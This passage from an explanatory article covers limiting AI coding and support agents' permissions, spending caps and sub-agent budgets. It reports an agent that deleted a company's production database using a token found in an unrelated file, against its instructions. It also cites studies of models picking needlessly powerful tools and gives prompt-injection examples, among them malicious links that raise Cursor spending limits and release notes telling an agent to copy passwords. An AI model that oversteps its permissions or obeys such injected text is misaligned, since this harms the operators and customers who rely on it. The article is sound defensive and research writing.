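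OX's researchers turned this into a demonstration attack. When a team member clicks a malicious link, it puts a prompt into Cursor's chat, opens the billing page, raises the limit and saves it. A second link starts an endless series of expensive requests. The attacker needs no access to the team's account, because the links work with the permissions of whoever clicks them.

In September 2025, Cursor's documentation listed organisation-wide spending caps among the administrators' controls, so customers could easily assume that only administrators could change them. Cursor had a setting that reserved the controls for administrators, but it was off by default. OX notified Cursor on 3 December and had received no answer when it published.

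Cursor has since partly fixed the problem. According to Cursor's *Spend limits*, as of November 2026 only administrators can change a team's limit on the current subscription. On older Teams and Enterprise plans, any member can still change it when the administrators-only setting is off. An administrator on an older plan could miss this if they read only Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types*, which lists members as having no access to billing settings.

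When a user on Cursor's Enterprise plans has several limits, such as a personal one and a group one, Cursor applies the highest. Adding a low group limit may therefore change nothing. This differs from the four nested caps described earlier, where the tightest one applies. Lowering the team's limit also doesn't affect members who have an individual exception.

OX also criticised Amazon Bedrock for having no spending cap by default. In ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting*, AWS replied that this was not a security issue and that customers' own permissions determine who can modify quotas. That describes the control fairly, but it leaves customers to make sure that no agent holds the permission. In OX's tests, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved control of spending limits for administrators. OpenAI allows some delegation, but a delegated manager can't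 change the workspace's default limit or its billing settings, according to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*.

The web shop could create a "budget manager" role and assign it to two people and no agents. The role has to include every operation that lets an agent spend more: raising the cap, resetting the counter, shortening the period and moving the agent to another project. The right to assign roles needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can become a budget manager. If a developer who holds the role starts an agent under her own login, the agent can raise the cap too.

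### A key in an unrelated file

A role restricts an agent only while the agent uses its own credential. According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 after an agent found a different credential. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a little over a day later.

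The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. A single call using the token deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

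The project's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the model acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked.

Crane claims that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's own version of events, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. The token in this case covered the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious.

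Crane and Abdelwahab may both be partly right. Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane on environments and projects, but its only option with permissions for particular actions is a login procedure for outside applications. A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have deleted production data. If the domains belonged to the production system, though, Crane would have needed a production token, which might still have been able to delete the volume.

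Crane wrote that his latest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. The company has since added the same delay to the API.

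The web shop's table of allowed operations would not have prevented such a deletion. A developer might run the dependency agent on her laptop, where an old configuration file contains an account-wide hosting key. If the agent uses that key, the hosting provider accepts it as valid and applies its permissions. The agent's role and boundary have no effect because they belong to another identity. The agent therefore has the combined permissions of every credential it can read.

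The operator should therefore search the repository for forgotten keys and run the agent in a sandbox that contains only the repository and the agent's own credential. The sandbox should also block all network connections except those through the gateway, so that any key the agent does find is of little use. Delayed deletion helps if these measures fail, though it can't undo data theft.

### Too wide or too many

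One objection to roles is that the permissions an agent needs vary from task to task. On most nights, the dependency agent only edits a few version numbers. One night it may need the payment provider's test account, and on another a private package from a different team. Ten such optional permissions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A single role with all ten grants more than the agent needs almost every night. Creating a separate role for each combination is unmanageable, a problem that predates agents and that administrators call role explosion.

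Rules based on attributes can replace many similar roles. With a reader and a writer role for each of 12 repositories, the shop would need 24 roles. One rule could instead let an agent write to a repository if both carry the same team label and the branch name begins with the agent's name. The labels then become as sensitive as the permissions, because an agent that can relabel a repository can give itself access. Reviews also become harder, because the operator has to evaluate the rule for every agent and repository to see who has access.

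Conditions restrict when a permission works. AWS lets customers limit calls by region, resource label, time of day and the network they come from. The dependency agent's credential could be set to work only between 1 and 5 a.m. and only from the shop's own network, which would make a stolen copy much less useful. These conditions wouldn't stop the agent itself from making a harmful call during those hours from that network.

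The third reply is to use sessions again: the operator keeps the agent's normal role small and activates an additional one for a particular job. Microsoft recommends that the extra role expire automatically when the workflow ends, and AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. If the agent needs the payment test account for one hour every 20 days, it holds that permission for 1 hour in 480.

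That figure overstates the gain in safety, because the dangerous hours aren't random. Malicious text in the payment library's release notes reaches the agent during the payment update, when the extra role is active. The short session still protects the test account against everything the agent reads on the other 19 days.

A person or program also has to decide when to activate the role. For scheduled jobs, the launcher can decide based on the job type. If the agent needs more permissions partway through, a person can approve the request, but frequent requests may lead people to approve them without reading. An activated role covers a whole session, so an operator who wants to treat individual calls differently needs a policy that checks each one.

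### Permissions that combine across agents

Roles that are reasonable one by one can be dangerous together, and Microsoft advises operators to analyse them in combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to do this before the agents run:

1. The operator arranges the company's resources in a tree, with departments below the company and individual resources at the bottom. If the smallest group that contains two resources is *D* levels below the top, the distance between them is 2^−(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2.
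2. A program looks for pairs of agents that can meet, either because one can write something the other can read or because they can exchange messages.
3. For a shared resource, it finds the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For messages, it compares all the resources that the two agents can use. If the result reaches a threshold, it draws an arrow from the first agent to the second.
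4. It follows the arrows from each agent and adds the permissions of every agent it reaches to that agent's own.

Parisel calls the resulting set the agent's effective autonomy. The system passes if no agent's set spans too great a distance, the operator has authorised every arrow, and no agents match any of three patterns. In the first, an agent influences another agent whose access it can approve. In the second, an agent influences whoever approves its access. In the third, connected agents can reach two areas the company wants to keep apart, such as payments and production.

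This could catch the web shop's problem with the build pipeline. The dependency agent writes code, and the pipeline reads both that code and the order database. If code and orders belong to different departments, they are at least 1/2 apart. That is well above the threshold of 0.21875 in Parisel's example, so the program would draw an arrow and add the pipeline's permission to change orders to the dependency agent's set. The operator would have to list the pipeline as though it were an agent, because the analysis covers only what is listed.

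The same threshold could hide the problem with the review agent. The dependency agent writes the pull request that the review agent reads and approves, which fits the second pattern. But if both agents work only on the shop's code, two levels below the top of the tree, the distance is at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625, so the program draws no arrow and reports nothing. Setting the threshold to zero would reveal the pattern, but then every meeting would count. If the shop's five agents could all exchange messages, the program would treat each of them as holding the permissions of all five.

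For a small company with five agents and ten permissions each, the program compares at most 5 × 4 × 10² = 2,000 pairs. Keeping the tree, sensitivity labels and list of approvals accurate would take far more work. Parisel also acknowledges that the distance ignores what an agent does to a resource, so reading the order database and deleting it count the same. The method ignores the order of events as well, so it may flag a chain of actions that could never happen.

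Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company with ten agents and hasn't tested it on a real one. In that example, two pairs of agents match a forbidden pattern even though each agent stays within its own limits. The analysis can therefore find patterns that a review of single roles would miss, but nobody has measured how many of its warnings would be worth acting on.

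## Narrowing access to the current task

The dependency agent's role lets it write to any file on its own branch, but tonight it only has to update the payment library, which a few files use. In tests, many models use more authority than their task needs, so trusting the model to touch only those files is risky.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 invented tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task. Three had narrow permissions, and three had more than the task needed, such as administrator rights or a way around a safety check. The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call would have worked. The agents had five turns per task.

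Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool in over 30% of the tasks before trying every narrow one. Qwen3-8B did so most often, in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These figures exclude cases where an agent used a stronger tool after all three narrow ones had failed once, even though a retry would have succeeded.

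Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make them less likely to choose needlessly strong tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate benchmark, but its rate of choosing needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models in the prompt to use the least privilege reduced this rate, but the reduction was smaller once narrow tools had failed.

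Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to prefer narrow tools. The models learned first from worked examples, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with narrow tools and penalised early use of strong ones. Qwen3-8B's rate dropped from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the three models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on general tests. The training tasks followed the same design as the test tasks, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools. The benchmark also excluded cases where a narrow tool can't do the job, which may arise in real work.

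### Four places to narrow access

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the model's choice can limit access at four points.

| What the operator narrows | Example for the payment update |
|---|---|
| Tools the model sees | The agent gets no tool for messaging customers |
| Use of a tool at this step | The agent can't open a pull request until the tests pass |
| Arguments | The agent can edit only files that use the payment library |
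| Data returned | The agent gets release notes only for the versions it is skipping |

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a program that classifies each task and narrows access within the outer limit set by the role.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) narrows the list of tools by hiding each risky one until a trusted step has established a particular fact. For example, the tool for sending email appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The web shop could hide the pull request tool until a test program outside the model records a pass.

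Iyer and Babu tested 80 invented tasks with a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. When a filter showed only the tools needed next, but was not based on risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With risk-based gating, none did. Tests with seven real models gave the same results for the filter and the gating. These results follow largely from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the program doesn't offer. They don't show whether an operator could label real tools correctly. The defence also fails if injected text can establish the required fact.

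Even when an agent has the right tools, something has to check how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited let developers choose which tools are available but didn't authorise each call by default. *SkillScope* (2026) looks for excessive actions in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular kinds of work. Of 68,312 skills, it identified 6,590 (about 10%) with more privilege than their tasks needed. With its restrictions in place, 88.56% fewer excessive actions ran, and the paper reports that legitimate tasks still succeeded.

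Surapani and colleagues review AgenTRIM, which limits the tools an agent sees at each step, and PAuth, which authorises individual operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) narrows the permissions an agent receives on a user's accounts.

Limits on data protect information that a permitted call would otherwise expose. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the web shop's support agent needs the parcel's status and expected delivery date but not the customer's payment details. A gateway can remove the payment details before the model receives the order. *ToolMinimize* (2026) instead limits the data an agent sends, by rewriting its tool calls to include less personal data. Its 90 test scenarios used simulated patterns of model behaviour, so they show whether the rewriting works but not how often current models share too much.

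### A policy for one call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language for rules about tools and their arguments. In simplified form, a rule for tonight's edits might look like this:

```
allow write_file when
    repository == "shop"
    and branch == "agent/payment-update"
    and (path == "packages.json" or path matches "^src/checkout/")

forbid write_file when
    path matches "^src/checkout/keys/"
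```

The symbol `^` marks the beginning of the path, so the agent may edit the package list and anything in the checkout folder except its keys.

Suppose the payment library has renamed a function, and the agent wants to correct a call to it in `src/checkout/pay.js`. The check takes four steps:

1. The surrounding program passes the proposed call to the policy checker.
2. The checker tries the "forbid" rule first. The file isn't in the keys folder, so the rule doesn't apply.
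3. The checker tries the "allow" rule. The repository, branch and path all match.
4. The file tool makes the edit.

Now suppose a release note contains an injected instruction to change `src/login/session.js` so that it copies customers' passwords. The model attempts the edit, which the agent's role permits because the file is on its branch. The checker blocks the call by default because no rule allows edits to that path. The model receives a message explaining the refusal and can return to the payment update.

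The checker has to compare the file's real location with the permitted folder, because a path such as `src/checkout/../login/session.js` begins with that folder but the two dots lead back out of it. The operator also has to restrict the command-line tool, which is harder because one line of text can contain many different operations. The rule does not restrict what the agent writes, so injected text could still lead the agent to add harmful code to `pay.js`. A developer therefore has to review the change before merging it.

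### How Progent writes and updates policies

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a model write them. Before the run, the model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools. It hasn't read any emails or web pages yet, so injected text can't influence these rules. People can add fixed rules, and the model's rules can't permit anything the fixed rules forbid.

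Some tasks need more access than the request suggests. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now has to read other emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

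Progent can revise the policy after each tool call:

1. A model looks at the request and the call, without the result, and judges whether the policy might need to change.
2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refused.
4. If it doesn't, Progent adopts the new policy. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

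If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent adopts a new policy *P′* automatically only when:

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

In the email example, adding the tools for reading other emails and posting to Slack requires approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't. If the injected instruction leads the model to propose a rule that allows email to the attacker, the solver detects the wider access and Progent asks for approval. Progent also asks when a proposal removes one permission and adds another.

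The solver guarantees that access can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls the model's proposals. It can't check whether the first policy was right or whether a change should be approved. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of Progent, warns that malicious text could lead to updates that relax the rules. The solver now catches such updates, so safety depends on who or what approves them.

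### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks, using GPT-4o as the agent and to write the policies. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Most remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

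In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for wider access, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore didn't stop any attacks, and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Rejecting all requests stopped slightly more attacks than approving them all.

When a person reviewed the first policy and every request, no attacks succeeded. But the researchers assumed that the reviewer rejected malicious addresses and never allowed money transfers to arbitrary recipients. Real reviewers may be less careful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, though many of those requests were probably legitimate.

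Progent generates fewer approval requests than a system that requires approval for every call. On AgentDojo, 6% of its policy updates needed approval. If the dependency agent's policy were updated after each of its 50 steps and 6% of those updates needed approval, someone would have to answer about three requests per run.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, though slightly fewer with some models. A simpler defence, which selected whole tools before the run, completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks. It could only allow or block a tool entirely, whereas Progent could allow a message to one person and block a message to another. Progent also completed more tasks when its policy could grow than when the initial policy was fixed.

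These results relied partly on human help. For AgentDojo, the researchers allowed harmless read-only tools in advance, so the model didn't have to get those permissions right. They also excluded two attacks that persuade an agent to book a different legitimate hotel. Progent can't prevent such attacks, because the task permits the harmful action.

### Showing agents what access costs

Progent can refuse a call, but it doesn't show the model in advance which permitted option uses the least authority. Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, would put a price on access and show the model that price.

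An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily gain more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each temporary grant uses units from a budget that refills over time, much like the token bucket for requests. These units are separate from the money spent on model calls. Some combinations of access are forbidden no matter how many units the agent has.

In the proposal's example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3, and permission to administer 9. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

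*s* × (total weight of borrowed permissions), with *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The main forbidden combination is text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. With one of these present, *s* is 1.5. With two, *s* is 3, and the system refuses to add the third.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository and has read public comments, which are untrusted. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing both read and write access uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3 because writing to a public repository adds a second part of the combination. If the agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access as well for another six and returns both, it uses 93 units, including a surcharge.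 Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

The model would see the price of each tool before choosing one. It would also see what its unused permissions were costing and could return them early. If the system refused a request, it would give the reason and any cheaper alternative. Permissions would expire after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing, even if the model ignored this information.

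Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a public comment contains instructions for the agent to publish the user's private code. The budget limits how much the agent can read, and it runs out after the agent borrows access to eight private repositories. The rule on combinations prevents the leak by blocking the agent from writing to a public repository, which would complete the forbidden combination. The block remains after the loans end because the agent may still have private code in its history. The simulation's numbers are illustrative, so they aren't evidence of how well the system would work.

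The dependency agent reads release notes written by strangers, reads the shop's private code and changes a branch. If changing the branch counts as the third part, the rule would also stop the agent from doing its job. The proposal's example counts only writes to public repositories, so the agent could still work. But the build pipeline runs code from that branch and may have internet access, so a write to a private branch could also leak data. The operator's labels therefore have to cover the agent's authority as well as its permissions.

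#### Do models respond to the information?

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this idea on the same 544 tasks that Yang and colleagues used. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" for a normal personnel form and "administer, cost 8/10" for a direct change to the employee database. The agent could still choose the stronger tool.

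The notes reduced premature use of stronger tools in every model that had a measurable problem, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes in the same format about response times didn't do this, so the effect depended on their content. In most models, however, the notes mainly delayed use of the stronger tool until all the narrow ones had failed once.

Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, raising the share of tasks completed without a stronger tool in seven of the eight models. In the best case, the share rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, which still left almost half the tasks unfinished or completed with unnecessary authority. The experiment had no enforced budget, so it doesn't show whether models would choose differently if they could run out of units.

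A model wrote the notes, and an independent person checked a sample of 150. The two agreed on the type of privilege for 82% of the sample. When they disagreed, the person usually considered the tool more powerful than the model did. An operator should keep tool suppliers from writing these notes, because a malicious supplier could describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

### Who should write the policy

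If a model writes the policy, its mistakes become the rules that the checker enforces. Suppose a developer asks the dependency agent to "sort out everything affected by the payment update". The model may allow edits to the whole repository, and the checker will enforce a policy that is far too broad. Or the model may allow edits only to the checkout folder, and the checker will block necessary changes to the refund code in `src/orders`, which also calls the renamed function.

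People may notice these problems, but they don't have time to write a policy for every run. A single policy for all package updates has to cover every file that any update might need, so the operator ends up with the broad role again. Zhu and colleagues object that hand-written policies require security expertise and that models in the enforcement process provide no rigorous guarantee.

MiniScope instead uses the fact that one permission in an online service may include another. For example, permission to manage a calendar may include permission to read it. If a task needs only the reading permission, a program can choose it without using a model to judge how dangerous each option is.

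There isn't always a single least-privileged option. Suppose the dependency agent could find out which version of a package the company uses by reading either every file in one repository or only the package lists in all of them. Neither option includes the other, so neither is clearly the least privileged. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines how much of real permission catalogues can be ordered by inclusion in this way. It notes that MiniScope chooses between the remaining options by assigning costs, which somebody has to decide on.

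In CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts what access a task needs before it sees the repository or any tool output. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed limit for the task. This timing prevents text hidden in a file from influencing the prediction, but it also means the model can't take the files' contents into account.

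For a regular job such as package updates, the operator can avoid much of this dilemma by having a person write one template with blanks for the package, the branch and the permitted files. When the payment library needs an update, the launcher fills in the package and branch. An ordinary program searches the shop's code for files that use the library and adds them to the permitted files. These would include the refund code, without anyone having to guess that it was needed.

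Requests from developers vary more, so a model may have to write those policies. The role then limits the damage an overly broad policy can do. A person can also review the few permissions with serious consequences, such as sending data outside the company, and leave the choice of ordinary files to the model.

### The cost of refusals

A policy that wrongly refuses only 1% of necessary calls can still disrupt many runs. If the dependency agent makes 50 necessary calls and each has an independent 1% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one false refusal is:

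1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

At 0.1%, it is about 5%. These errors won't be independent, because one missing folder can cause many refusals in the same run and none in the next.

Suppose the policy omits the refund code. The agent updates the checkout, but the tests still fail because refunds use the old function name. At three in the morning, it asks for permission to edit the refund file, and nobody is there to approve it. The run can pause until someone arrives, which delays the update, or it can continue, in which case the agent may use its remaining steps looking for another solution.

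A refusal could lead an agent to try a more dangerous tool. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models used stronger tools more often after failures, though those failures were temporary errors and agents might react differently to an explicit refusal. The surrounding program should still show the agent what it may do instead, and end the run if the agent keeps trying to get around the rule.

The performance of risk-based tool gating depends heavily on its settings. In Iyer and Babu's tests, a badly tuned version stopped every attack but blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised risky tool, and overall task success fell to 89%. With better settings, the system still stopped every attack and agents completed all the tasks. In the tests with real models, the authorisation steps increased average token use by 17% compared with a filter that ignored risk.

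Having a model update the policy also takes time. If the dependency agent's program makes a ten-second model call after each of 50 steps, the run takes more than eight minutes longer. If each call has 3,000 model tokens of input, the calls add 60 cents, not counting the cost of output and any new policies. The delay matters mainly for the support agent.

Surapani and colleagues call for tests of authorisation systems to measure false refusals, delays and the burden on users. The web shop's operator can start by running a new policy for a few nights without enforcing it, while the existing role stays in force. The checker records every call it would have refused, and someone then decides which of those calls the task needed.

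## Passing authority and budget to sub-agents

On a busy night, the dependency agent may assign the payment library to one sub-agent, the date library to another and a batch of small packages to a third. Each sub-agent needs a budget for model calls and access to the shop's code. The launcher must set how much of the dependency agent's budget and access to pass on.

Copying all of an agent's authority and budget to its sub-agents is easy but gives them too much. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, gives the example of agents that work only on a company's projects but inherit their user's rights over personnel records. The alternative is attenuation, which means passing on reduced authority or budget that the receiver can't expand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to capability systems, where the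 holder of a capability should be able to derive a weaker one from it but never a stronger one.

### Intersecting, counting and dividing

Permissions, depth and money each need a different rule.

| Limit | Rule for a sub-agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Keep those that both the parent and the sub-agent's role have | The parent may edit its whole branch and the role covers the checkout folder, so the sub-agent may edit that folder on that branch |
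| Recursion depth | Add one to the parent's depth | A sub-agent of the first agent has depth 1 |
| Money | Deduct the sub-agent's share from the parent's budget | The parent gives away $4 and has $4 less |

The launcher can work out each sub-agent's permissions separately, because one sub-agent's permission to read the shop's code doesn't reduce another's. It can do the same for depth, which siblings don't affect in one another. But a dollar that one sub-agent spends is no longer available to the others.

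Treating money like a permission is a mistake. If the parent's cap is $20 and each sub-agent's role also allows $20, the intersection is $20, so every sub-agent gets the full cap. Each cap looks correct on its own, but two sub-agents could together spend $40.

### Dividing $20

Suppose the first agent has spent $5 of its $20 when it starts three sub-agents. The launcher gives each of them $4 and leaves the first agent $3:

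$5 + 3 × $4 + $3 = $20

Each sub-agent can take 27 steps with its $4. The first agent can take only about nine more with its $3, because it has already taken 31 and now sends a long history with every call. That should be enough to read three summaries and run the tests. Each sub-agent can divide its own $4 in the same way, and the run still can't cost more than $20.

If each of the 13 agents in the full tree instead received its own copy of the $20 cap, together they could spend $260 without any of them exceeding its limit. The $60 daily cap on the service identity would stop them before that, but one run would have used up the whole day's budget.

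All 13 agents could instead draw on the single $20 counter described earlier, so that no money sits idle in one agent's share while another needs it. But a stuck sub-agent could then spend everything, including the money the first agent needs to combine the results. Separate shares limit a stuck sub-agent's losses to $4, though one sub-agent may have to stop ten cents short of finishing while another has $2 left.

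### How a divided budget limits depth

A divided budget also limits recursion. If every sub-agent gets at most half of its parent's budget, an agent at depth *d* has at most *B*/2*ᵈ*, where *B* is the budget of the whole run. An agent that can't pay for its first call, at cost *m*, can't do anything, so:

*B*/2*ᵈ* ≥ *m*, and therefore *d* ≤ log₂(*B*/*m*)

With *B* = $20 and *m* = $0.04, the logarithm is 8.97, so the depth can't exceed 8. An agent at depth 8 has at most 7.8 cents, enough for one call. At depth 9 it would have 3.9 cents, which doesn't cover the first prompt.

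How deep the sub-agents can go depends much more on the share of its budget that a parent gives each one than on the price of a call. Switching to a model that costs a tenth as much raises the maximum depth only from 8 to 12, whereas limiting each sub-agent to a fifth of its parent's budget, as in the example with $4 shares, lowers it to 3.

The budget also limits the total number of agents. At 4 cents for each agent's first call, $20 pays for at most 500 agents, however they are arranged. The operator intended only 13, so separate limits on depth and fan-out are still necessary. The budget is a backstop in case someone sets those limits wrongly.

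Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a blockchain, has used a rule like this since 2016. Users pay for computation in units called gas, and a program that calls another can pass it some of the remaining gas. The proposal *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) introduced the rule, which limits a call to 63/64 of the caller's remaining gas. If the caller asks to pass on more, the network passes on the maximum instead of reporting an error.

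Ethereum already had a fixed limit of 1,024 nested calls, but attackers could exploit it. A malicious program could call itself 1,023 times before calling someone else's program, which would malfunction because it could make no calls of its own. Buterin estimated that the gas rule would limit depth to about 340 in practice, so programs would run short of gas before they reached the fixed limit.

The maximum call depth depends on gas prices. *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs*, a later note on Ethereum, calculates that a call *d* levels deep can receive at most *G* × (63/64)*ᵈ*, where *G* is the initial amount of gas. With 30 million gas and at least 114 gas per call, the maximum depth is 792, or 528 after subtracting the cost of the calls themselves. The maximum rose from 340 because calls had become cheaper and users could spend more gas at once. The note also calls the 63/64 rule needlessly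 complicated and proposes replacing it with direct limits on memory, which the rule was partly meant to protect.

With a share of 63/64, the dependency agent's $20 would allow a depth of 394, so an operator who wants the budget to limit depth usefully has to choose a much smaller share. The launcher should also report when it reduces a request, because a sub-agent that receives $4 instead of the $8 its parent asked for may not be able to finish.

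### The conservation law in Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan state the rule for dividing budgets as a conservation law. If agent *j* consumes *cⱼ* of some resource and the whole system has a budget of *B*, then:

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ* ≤ *B*

The law applies separately to money, model tokens, web searches and every other resource with a limit. It holds whether agents work in parallel, take turns or start further agents.

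A coordinator first sets aside a reserve, typically 10% to 15% of the budget. It then splits the rest equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents request, with a maximum per request. The first agent's $3 reserve is 15% of its $20 budget. If the payment library looked twice as hard as each of the other two jobs, a proportional split of the $12 would give it $6 and the others $3 each.

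When an agent finishes, its unspent money goes into a pool with the reserve:

pool = reserve + unspent budgets of finished agents

If the sub-agent working on the date library finishes after spending $2.50 of its $4, the unspent $1.50 raises the pool from $3 to $4.50. The launcher can use this to help the sub-agent struggling with the payment library. The formula doesn't subtract what the launcher has already handed out, so the launcher must do so itself or it could give away the same $1.50 twice.

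#### Allocations and actual consumption

One of Ye and Tan's four experiments tested the conservation law directly. Three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked in sequence on 50 topics. They shared a limit of 100,000 model tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Ye and Tan report no violations of the law.

But one agent used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget before the program stopped it. The other agents evidently left enough unused to absorb the excess. If all three had exceeded their full shares by 40%, they would have used 140,000 tokens. Ensuring that the allocations add up to no more than the total budget therefore keeps total consumption within it only if each agent also stays within its share. Ye and Tan's program couldn't guarantee this because it counted a call's tokens only after the call finished. Reserving each call's maximum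 token use in advance, as described earlier, prevents such overruns.

Other models scored the quality of the reports. The variance of the scores was 26.7 times lower with budgets, but one disastrous report in the group without budgets accounts for most of that difference. With that report excluded, the variance was only 1.4 times lower, and the statistical evidence for any difference was moderate.

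Another experiment used a single agent on 50 logic puzzles, with three combinations of reasoning effort and time limit.

| Setting | Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Low effort | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Medium effort | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

Ye and Tan interpret this as a trade-off between resources and quality. The highest and lowest success rates differ by 16 percentage points, and the timeout rates differ by the same amount, so the short time limit may explain the whole gap. Either way, a share that is too small can make a sub-agent fail at a task it could have completed. The parent's budget then has to cover both the failed attempt and the repeat.

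The remaining two experiments, discussed earlier, covered code review and crisis communication. They tested limits on steps and tokens rather than how to divide a budget.

### Reach along a chain of agents

Permissions and money come together in a scheme from Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*. It gives every agent a scope with four parts:

- *R*, the resources it may use
- *A*, the types of action it may take
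- *D*, the classes of data it may handle
- *X*, the pairs of action types that must not occur together

When an agent starts a sub-agent, software outside the model combines the parent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The symbol ∪ means that the result contains everything in either set, so a sub-agent has to obey the prohibitions of both scopes. It keeps only the permissions that both scopes contain.

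Six ceilings also limit delegation depth, compute cost, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations of actions across domains, and a running total called the blast radius. For the blast radius, the operator scores each resource from 0 to 1 based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard damage would be to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's illustration, a shared team document scores 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88.

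An agent's reach consists of the resources in its scope whose scores fit within what remains of its blast radius:

reach = resources in *R* with a score of at most (ceiling − amount consumed)

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's reach can't exceed its parent's:

1. The sub-agent's *R* contains only resources that are also in the parent's *R*.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
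3. The sub-agent starts with the amount its parent has already consumed, and this amount can only grow.
4. The sub-agent therefore has no more blast radius left than its parent, so any resource that fits within its remainder also fits within the parent's.

The same argument applies to each further delegation, so reach can't grow anywhere along the chain.

Step 3 is essential because it stops an agent from getting around its own limit by delegating. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 1 uses the shared document, which consumes 0.40. It has 0.60 left, so it can no longer open the customer's record, which scores 0.72. A sub-agent with the same ceiling could open the record if it started from zero, but not if it inherits the 0.40 that its parent has consumed.

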